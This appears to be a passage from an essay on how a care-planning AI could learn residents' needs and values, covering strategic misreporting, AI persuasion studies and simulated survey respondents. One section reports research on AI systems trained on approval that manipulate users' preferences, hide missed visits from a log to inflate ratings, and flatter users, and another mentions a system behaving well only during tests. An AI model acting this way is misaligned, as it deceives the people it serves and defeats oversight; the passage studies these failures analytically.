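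The widow may also exaggerate, especially if her answer decides how much care she gets. Suppose she and two neighbours share 12 visits a week, and the planner divides the visits in proportion to the need each one reports. She really needs four visits, and her neighbours need six each.

| What the residents report | Widow gets | Each neighbour gets |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 4, 6 and 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
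| Only the widow exaggerates: 6, 6 and 6 | 4 | 4 |
| The neighbours respond by doubling: 6, 12 and 12 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Everyone doubles their true need: 8, 12 and 12 | 3 | 4.5 |

The widow needs four visits and gets them by claiming six. But her neighbours can do the same, and if everyone doubles their claim, the planner allocates the visits as before and no longer knows how much care anyone needs.

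Voting has a similar weakness. In the earlier Borda count example, "longest-waiting" beat "frailest" by 140 points to 120. If 21 of the 60 residents who prefer "frailest" falsely rank "longest-waiting" last, "longest-waiting" drops to 119 points and "frailest" wins.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers rules that let people submit any ranking, pick one winner from those rankings without using chance, and allow at least three options to win. Under every such rule, either the same person always gets their favourite, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

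The theorem does not show that people will often lie. To gain by lying, a person needs a good idea of how others will answer, and in a survey of 50,000 people, one false answer has almost no effect on the result. The risk of lying is greater when a few dozen residents compete for visits and each person's answer determines her own care.

When people's wishes have a simpler structure, some rules give them no reason to misstate their needs. Suppose each resident wants as close as possible to the number of visits she needs. The planner could give everyone what they ask for up to a common limit, set so that all the visits are used. With 12 visits and true needs of four, six and six, the limit is four and everyone gets four. The widow would gain nothing by asking for six, nor would her neighbours by asking for 12. The economist Yves Sprumont analysed this rule in 1991. Its drawback is that asking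 for more than the limit makes no difference, so a neighbour who really needed ten visits would still get four. To give her more, the town would have to send someone to assess her at home.

### Influence by the asker

People sometimes tell a machine things they would not tell a person. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau reported on a survey of university graduates whose answers they could check against the university's records. Graduates admitted embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, more often and more accurately on a web form than to a telephone interviewer. The results for a recorded voice fell between the two. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people talking to an animated interviewer were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves if they believed no human was controlling it.

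Both experiments predate AI interviewers that can hold a free conversation. They suggest that the widow might admit to a machine that she can't manage the stairs, but that probably depends on who she thinks will read the transcript, since she fears what the council will do with the information.

An AI interviewer can also introduce a bias that would partly cancel out across many human interviewers. If a hundred people carry out a survey, one may nod at hopeful answers and another at gloomy ones. When Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users, any slant in its follow-up questions could have pushed them all the same way. Suggested options can have a similar effect. IRDA's suggestions led some people in the apple-picking study to rethink what they meant by respect.

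*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI can shift people's views when it tries to. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI systems including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved people by about 14 points. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare, moved them by 8, and professional canvassers by 7.

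The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also reports that AI has persuaded people mainly through factual detail in large experiments, while studies disagree about whether tailoring a message to the person adds much.

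These systems had instructions to persuade, so an AI that only asks questions probably has a much smaller effect. But a planner that explains the options to the widow also supplies information, and could sway her just by giving ten facts about afternoon visits and two about morning ones. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping explanations short and giving each option equal space.

Waiting may also help. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, when the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the widow still prefers afternoons months after the conversation, the planner's explanation is less likely to be the reason. They tested only single conversations, though, and a planner that calls every few days might renew its influence each time.

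Evidence that these conversations change behaviour is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus they could donate to charity, and those who had talked to an AI gave 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices had real rewards. An interviewer may therefore influence people's answers without affecting their behaviour.

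### When approval is the reward

So far, the planner has influenced the widow by accident or because it was told to. Training can also give a system an unintended incentive to influence people. If a developer rewards the planner for residents' ratings, the planner can earn better ratings by arranging better care, but also by changing what residents want or what they see.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the problem of changing what people want. Standard methods treat a person's reward function as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on her state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. A system that collects a rating at every step then maximises

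Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the system's action, and θₜ is her state of mind at step *t*. Because an action now affects θ later, the system can gain by moving her into a state of mind in which she gives higher ratings.

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate the first one he sees at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by making him a believer, although he would have objected at the start. A planner could similarly schedule afternoon visits despite a few weeks of complaints if it learned that residents eventually stop wanting morning visits.

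Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to solve this by deciding which of a person's wishes should count, and they find problems with all of them. The table shows five of the eight applied to the widow.

| Wishes that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The planner may accept her disapproval now to gain her approval later |
| Those she had at the start | It may hold her to views that she has since dropped for good reasons |
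| Those she has at the end | It is free to shape her views along the way |
| Those she would have had without the planner | It gives up on helping her improve her views, and may still steer her |
| All those she could come to have, with each one preferring the plan to doing nothing | There may be no such plan except doing nothing |

Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably help either. It removes the incentive for influence that takes time to work. But clickbait works immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead would take into account the loss of trust that follows.

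Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study how AI systems can learn to change what people see. In RLHF, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, often without seeing everything it did. Suppose the widow's daughter rates the planner from an online log of visits. A missed visit is worth −5 to her, and a missed visit that the planner also hides is worth −6. When the log has no entry for a day, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the planner hid a missed visit and an 80% chance that no visit was due, which is worth 0. She therefore rates a day with no entry at −1.2 and a day with an honest record of a missed visit at −5, so training on her ratings teaches the planner to leave missed visits out of the log.

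Lang and colleagues say a system commits deceptive inflation when it scores better by making the person overestimate how well it is doing. The opposite fault, overjustification, is sacrificing real value to avoid being underestimated. A planner would do this if it required carers to spend half of each visit writing detailed notes. The researchers consider cases where what people see is fully determined by what happened. They prove that if training for people's approval then leads to a policy that is not truly best, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that would have won less approval.

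Both papers rely on theory and toy examples, but some evidence comes from language models. In a 2024 experiment by Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the few who were susceptible and behaved well with the rest. Lang and colleagues cite work by Jiaxin Wen and others in which people with limited time became worse at spotting a model's mistakes after it had been trained on human feedback. These models were small by 2026 standards. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested real people and found that those who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies more highly, so training on such ratings would reward flattery.

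Lang and colleagues show that modeling what the person can and cannot see can help. In their small experiments, it led to the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method had failed. But the developer has to know what people believe when they see nothing, and those beliefs differ from person to person. The town could more easily send someone to check a random sample of visits in full, and train the planner on those checks as well as on the daughter's ratings.

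### What people cannot judge

A steady, honest and uninfluenced answer can still be wrong if the person does not understand the choice. A panel member might support cutting every visit to 15 minutes without knowing that helping some residents wash takes half an hour. Participants in the kidney studies compared patients by years of life gained, and most had presumably never seen what a year of waiting for a transplant is like.

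Briefing can correct this kind of error when someone knows the missing fact and can explain it in the time available. To test a briefing, organisers can ask panel members what would happen to a particular resident under each rule, and compare their answers with the trial rota. This is a better test than asking people whether they feel well informed. In the persuasion experiments, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

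Briefing cannot supply facts that nobody knows, such as how many carers will resign in January. It is a poor substitute for experience, so a trial week with a new carer would be more useful to the widow than a longer leaflet. If its writers are wrong or biased, everyone who reads it may make the same mistake.

For some questions, the panel should therefore say which outcomes it cares about and leave the forecasts to people who can make them. The panel could decide how much extra waiting it would accept to prevent one fall, while nurses estimate how many falls each rota would cause. The two tasks can never be fully separated, but dividing them this way asks the panel for judgements it can make.

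### Which errors more answers can reduce

A larger sample reduces random error but not an error that everyone shares. If a true share of the population is *p*, a survey of *n* people has a shared bias of *b*, and *b* is small, then

typical error ≈ √(*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When *p* is 50% and the bias is 5 percentage points, a survey of 1,000 people has a typical error of 5.2 points, and a survey of 100,000 people still has a typical error of 5.0 points. Getting more replies to the council's postal consultation would likewise not remove its self-selection bias.

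The table ranks the errors from the easiest to the hardest to reduce by collecting more answers. It does not include changes of mind, because the later answer may be the right one.

| Source of error | Asking the same people again | Asking more people |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and close calls | Reduces it, unless a person is evenly torn | Reduces the noise, but not the pull towards 50% |
| Order of the options | Reduces it if the order changes | Cancels it in the total if the order varies at random |
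| Forgetting | Helps if the questions come soon after the event | Does not help |
| Wording | Shows how large it is if the wording changes | The same |
| Exaggeration to gain something | Does not help while the incentive remains | Helps only if each answer then matters less to the person giving it |
| Influence by a single AI interviewer | May strengthen it | Does not help |
| Facts that people cannot see or do not know | Does not help | Does not help |

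Inconsistent answers pull survey results towards 50%, an effect that is easy to overlook. Suppose 80% of residents favour a rule, but everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. About 72% of answers will then be in favour (0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14), and surveying more people would not correct this. Asking each person three times and taking their majority answer would raise the result to 77%.

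At the bottom of the table, even unlimited data may not be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that a system can have every possible comparison and a perfect model of a person's beliefs and still be unable to work out what she wants. If two outcomes always look the same to her, her ratings cannot show that she would value them differently. The log of visits could collect a million ratings from the daughter without showing how much she would mind a missed visit she never finds out about.

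The town can therefore get more from its budget by varying how it asks than by asking more people. With money for 2,000 interviews, it could question 1,000 residents, using different wording for half of them, and call 300 of them again a month later. The rest could pay for home visits to check what some of them said about their circumstances. The margin of error would rise from about 2 points to 3, but the council would learn whether its other errors were larger than that.

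## Whether predicted answers can replace asking

Interviews cost money, and the people interviewed forget, waver and sometimes exaggerate. If a language model could predict what the widow or the panel would say, the planner could consult a prediction before every booking for almost no money. It could also try each question in several wordings and both orders without tiring anyone, and ask what the panel would decide after a month of study instead of a weekend. The cost *c* in the ask-or-act rule would fall nearly to zero, so hardly any question would be too minor to ask.

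### The predicted committee

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in the LessWrong forum post *Human AI complementarity* that AI developers will have to keep consulting people, because values change and humans are by definition the more accurate source on human values. They doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking.

A commenter named Charlie disagreed, arguing that trying to make people more accurate is doomed because they give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own earlier answers when asked about them. Charlie thinks an AI should instead learn a notion of human values that is robust to this inconsistency. Charlie also argues that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee reviewing its proposals would say, since a committee is a physical system. The AI could make this prediction before an important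 decision and treat it as feedback, and if the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. Charlie adds that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a calculation inside the AI's own decision process.

Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone has to compare the predictions with what people actually think to know whether the predictions are accurate. They accept that people could be less involved once a system had passed such a test, but people would still be needed because values change and the system may drift. A system that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only during the test.

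Charlie accepts that humans are the source of information about human values, and Bridgers and colleagues accept that good predictions would reduce the need to ask. They disagree about whether AI systems can ever stop checking with people.

Predicted answers leave a planner no panel members to flatter, but they protect against manipulation less than they seem to. A planner that searches for the highest predicted approval tends to pick plans whose approval was overestimated. Suppose it drafts 1,000 rotas and the prediction is wrong about ten of them. If even one of those ten gets a score that is far too high, it will probably rank first, though a real panel could still refuse it.

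### How researchers build simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or group would. If it stands for one real person, researchers often call it a digital twin.

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, which tells the model to answer as, for example, an 84-year-old widow who lives alone and left school at 15. A richer prompt adds things the person has said, such as a long interview transcript or answers to earlier surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes one of the more elaborate versions, in which each "twin" is a model answering as one particular person. The twin received that person's demographic details, 71 of their answers to an earlier survey, and notes on what the profile implied, which GPT-5.1 wrote in the role of a social scientist. It then took the survey one question at a time,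 with access to its previous answers.

Developers can also train a model on past answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data from 85 people in an earlier survey and used data from 15 others to check the training. Each example gave the model one person's demographics and most of their answers, and the model learned to produce the rest. The fine-tuned model then answered new questions for 1,271 simulated people.

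### Interviews with 1,000 people

The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a sociologists' script that began with the person's life story. To simulate each person, the researchers put the whole transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o. The people and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions. Two weeks later, the people answered the same questions again.

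The simulations matched 69% of people's answers, while people matched 81% of their own when asked again. The headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, is the first figure divided by the second.

A 2026 revision repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled the interview. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first column of figures.

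| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

### Why relative accuracy looks higher

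Suppose the widow answers 100 questions twice and repeats 80 of her answers. If a model matches 68 of her answers, its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The division is reasonable because a model should not be marked down for her inconsistency.

But the division raises every score, including those of methods that use no information about her. In the 2026 results, predicting the most common answer for everybody scores 75%. The final column corrects for this by showing how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes. An interview closes half the gap, and demographics alone close almost none of it.

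A model can also predict a person's answers more reliably than she repeats them. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, as in the divisive kidney cases, will match her own earlier answer on a retest only 76% of the time. A model that always gave her usual answer would have a relative accuracy of 86% divided by 76%, or 113%. A score of 85% or 92% is therefore further from the best possible result than it seems.

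Park and colleagues also had people play five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompted simulations predicted these choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and the paper was revised after the company was founded.

### Digital twins on new questions

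*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for an average of 2.4 hours each so that researchers could build digital twins of them. In a first test, the twins reached a relative accuracy of 88%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then invited the same people back for a much harder test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

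| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. A near miss still scores high, which is why random answers score 0.629. Using the 500 answers gave no statistically detectable gain in accuracy over using 14 demographic facts. It did raise the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict which people will answer higher than others, to 0.197, but that is still weak. Neither newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, nor a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey raised it above 0.232.

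The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations. A survey of eight randomly chosen people would have about the same typical error, since 1/√8 is 0.35. Adding more twins would not reduce the error, because they all share it.

The choice of topics helps reconcile these results with the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues. The General Social Survey covers many of the same topics as the interviews, and survey answers helped most with other questions about attitudes, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new material. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be a poor basis for predicting answers about exercise. On familiar topics, though, their simulations given interviews and survey answers did capture individuals, agreeing with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64%. Simulations given only demographics agreed more often with the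 generic simulation (75%) than with the person (61%). The model was also newer, so the gain may not all come from the questions.

### Predicting groups

Groups are easier to predict than individuals because many individual errors cancel out. The strongest evidence comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 effects, such as how far a message changed people's support for a policy. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample in each condition and compared its average answers between conditions. Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised those results. An earlier version with slightly different data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using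 Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

A town could use such predictions to guess which of several letters would persuade the most residents to accept a new rota, but it should be more careful about using them to guess how many would accept. In the five experiments Park and colleagues ran, simulated effects also correlated closely with real ones (0.92), but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large.

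*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to be right. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3% after seeing a few examples, and the paper's own smaller model had an error of 4.7%. Both errors are low, but assigning every group the national figure also does fairly well. On another set of questions, that method had an error of 5.6%, compared with 4.5% for the smaller model. It works because most groups resemble the country as a whole, but someone still has to run a real survey to learn the national figure.

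### What predicted publics get wrong

The results were much worse in Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), which used twins running on Claude Opus 4.6 to replicate three surveys from early 2026. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from those of real people by an average of 12 percentage points. Pew built its totals from individual twins. Its researchers note that asking a model directly for a group's figures usually works better, but they chose twins to see where the model fails.

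The twins' answers varied too little. On nearly half the questions, no twin chose at least one of the options. None answered that abortion should be illegal in all cases, a view that 11% of Americans hold. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports a larger gap on trade between China and the United States, where 98% of twins answered that China benefits more, compared with 42% of people. A council that consulted twins instead of people would find consensus where there was none, and a method designed to protect minorities could not protect one whose views were missing from the data.

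The fit was also worse for some groups. The average error was 16 points for Republicans and 14 for Democrats, and 15 points for Black adults compared with 12.5 for white adults. Many errors were stereotypes. For example, 97% of Hispanic twins were likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 43% of Hispanic adults. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. In the town, these people may be the ones who most depend on home care.

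Predictions also missed recent changes. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that President Trump's approval among real respondents fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins put it at 46% both times. When asked whether it was acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces, a newly controversial subject, 67% of Republicans said yes but only 35% of Republican twins did. The polling firm Verasight found a similar pattern. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

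Fine-tuning does not remove the problem. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites Kim and Lee, whose model, trained on the General Social Survey, filled in missing answers well but did less well on questions nobody had asked before. Earlier polling on a question does not guarantee accuracy either. Pew had asked more than 120 of its questions in earlier years, and the average error on those was also 12 points.

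### Her opinion and her stairs

A model with detailed information about the widow may correctly predict that she still prefers independence to safety, but that information can't show that her stairs became impassable yesterday. If one resident in 100 loses the use of the stairs in any month, a model that always predicts "she can still climb them" will be right 99% of the time but will miss every resident who can't, and those are the cases the planner needs to hear about.

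A predicted answer adds no new information, because the planner computes it from data it already has. Under the ask-or-act rule, the prediction only works out what the planner's belief *b* already implied, whereas a real answer changes *b*. Prediction can still be useful, because real systems often miss what their data imply. Park and colleagues found that interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work. The guess is sensible, but it would be wrong for a student who had just started a job.

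This problem affects values less because they usually change more slowly, and people with similar histories often share them. But values can also depend on current circumstances. A panel member whose mother fell last week may vote differently on who should wait. To predict the panel's verdict, the planner would need current facts about every member's life, and it would have to ask for many of them.

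### Whether being asked matters in itself

Pew Research Center accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that the point of polling is to ask real people. The argument is stronger for decisions than for polls. If the planner correctly predicts that the widow would agree to a camera in her hall and installs it without asking, it has still wronged her, because she had not consented and had a right to refuse for any reason or none. Similarly, predicting that the panel would approve a rule does not give the rule the panel's authority, just as a perfect election forecast does not put the winner in office. If asked, the panel's members could have questioned the options, demanded a new one or walked out.

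Defenders of prediction can reply that people often accept decisions made without asking them. Councillors vote on behalf of residents, employers enrol staff in pension schemes by default, and doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what the patient would probably want. If a model predicts residents' views more accurately than their councillor does, it seems odd to trust the councillor's judgment but reject the model's predictions.

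The reply shows that nobody needs to be asked about everything, but none of these arrangements relies on accuracy alone. Residents elect their councillors and can remove them, staff can leave the pension scheme, and doctors rely on presumed wishes only while the patient cannot speak. Predictions could be used on similar terms. The widow might tell the planner to settle small matters without ringing her, as long as it lists what it decided and lets her reverse it. The planner's authority would then come from permission she actually gave, and predicting that she would give it would not be enough.

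Such a permission is better suited to decisions about the hour of a visit than to decisions about a camera or a rule that leaves some residents without care. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a paper that develops simulated respondents, similarly states that they must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. Building a twin requires a great deal of information about someone, which raises a separate question of consent. The participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed only to academic use of their twins.

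### Predictions that choose the questions, and answers that check them

Predictions can be useful without replacing answers. Bridgers and colleagues describe "hybridization", which combines human and AI judgements by relying on whichever is likely to be better in each case, based, for example, on how confident each is. The planner could rely on predictions for easy cases and use its calls for residents whose views are hard to predict or whose answers would change the rota. It could also drop drafts that the panel would almost certainly reject, so members have more time for the others.

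However, confidence alone is a poor guide to when to ask people. When 98% of twins agreed about trade with China, a system that consulted people only where its predictions were divided would have skipped the question. So the town also needs to check random predictions, including confident ones. The planner should record its predictions first, without information about which ones the town will check. If 60 random calls produce no disagreement, the town can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of predictions are wrong. This estimate applies only to the period and kind of question the calls covered.

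Real answers can also correct predicted survey results. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies designs that use predictions alongside human answers. Suppose a model predicts that 62% of a town's 10,000 adults support a rule. The council asks 400 of them at random and finds that 52% support it, but the model had predicted 61% for those 400. The predictions were nine points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the town is 53%.

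How much this saves depends on the correlation *r* between predictions and real answers. If the council gives the predictions the best possible weight and they cost nothing, *n* interviews become as informative as

*n*/(1 − *r*²)

interviews without predictions. With *r* at 0.8, 1,000 interviews would be worth about 2,800. At the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues measured, they would be worth about 1,040. For new questions about individuals, then, twins of that quality would save the council very little.

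A council might also try its questions on simulated respondents before sending them out. That could reveal a missing answer option, but it may not be a reliable test of wording. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research in which language models changed their answers in response to wording changes that made no difference to people, and did not show people's usual response biases.

Predictions about residents' circumstances can help the planner decide whom to call. With 50 calls a week, it could make 40 to the residents whose situation has most likely changed, such as those just out of hospital, and choose the other ten at random. If the random calls uncover changes at the same rate as the targeted ones, the predictions are not helping it choose.
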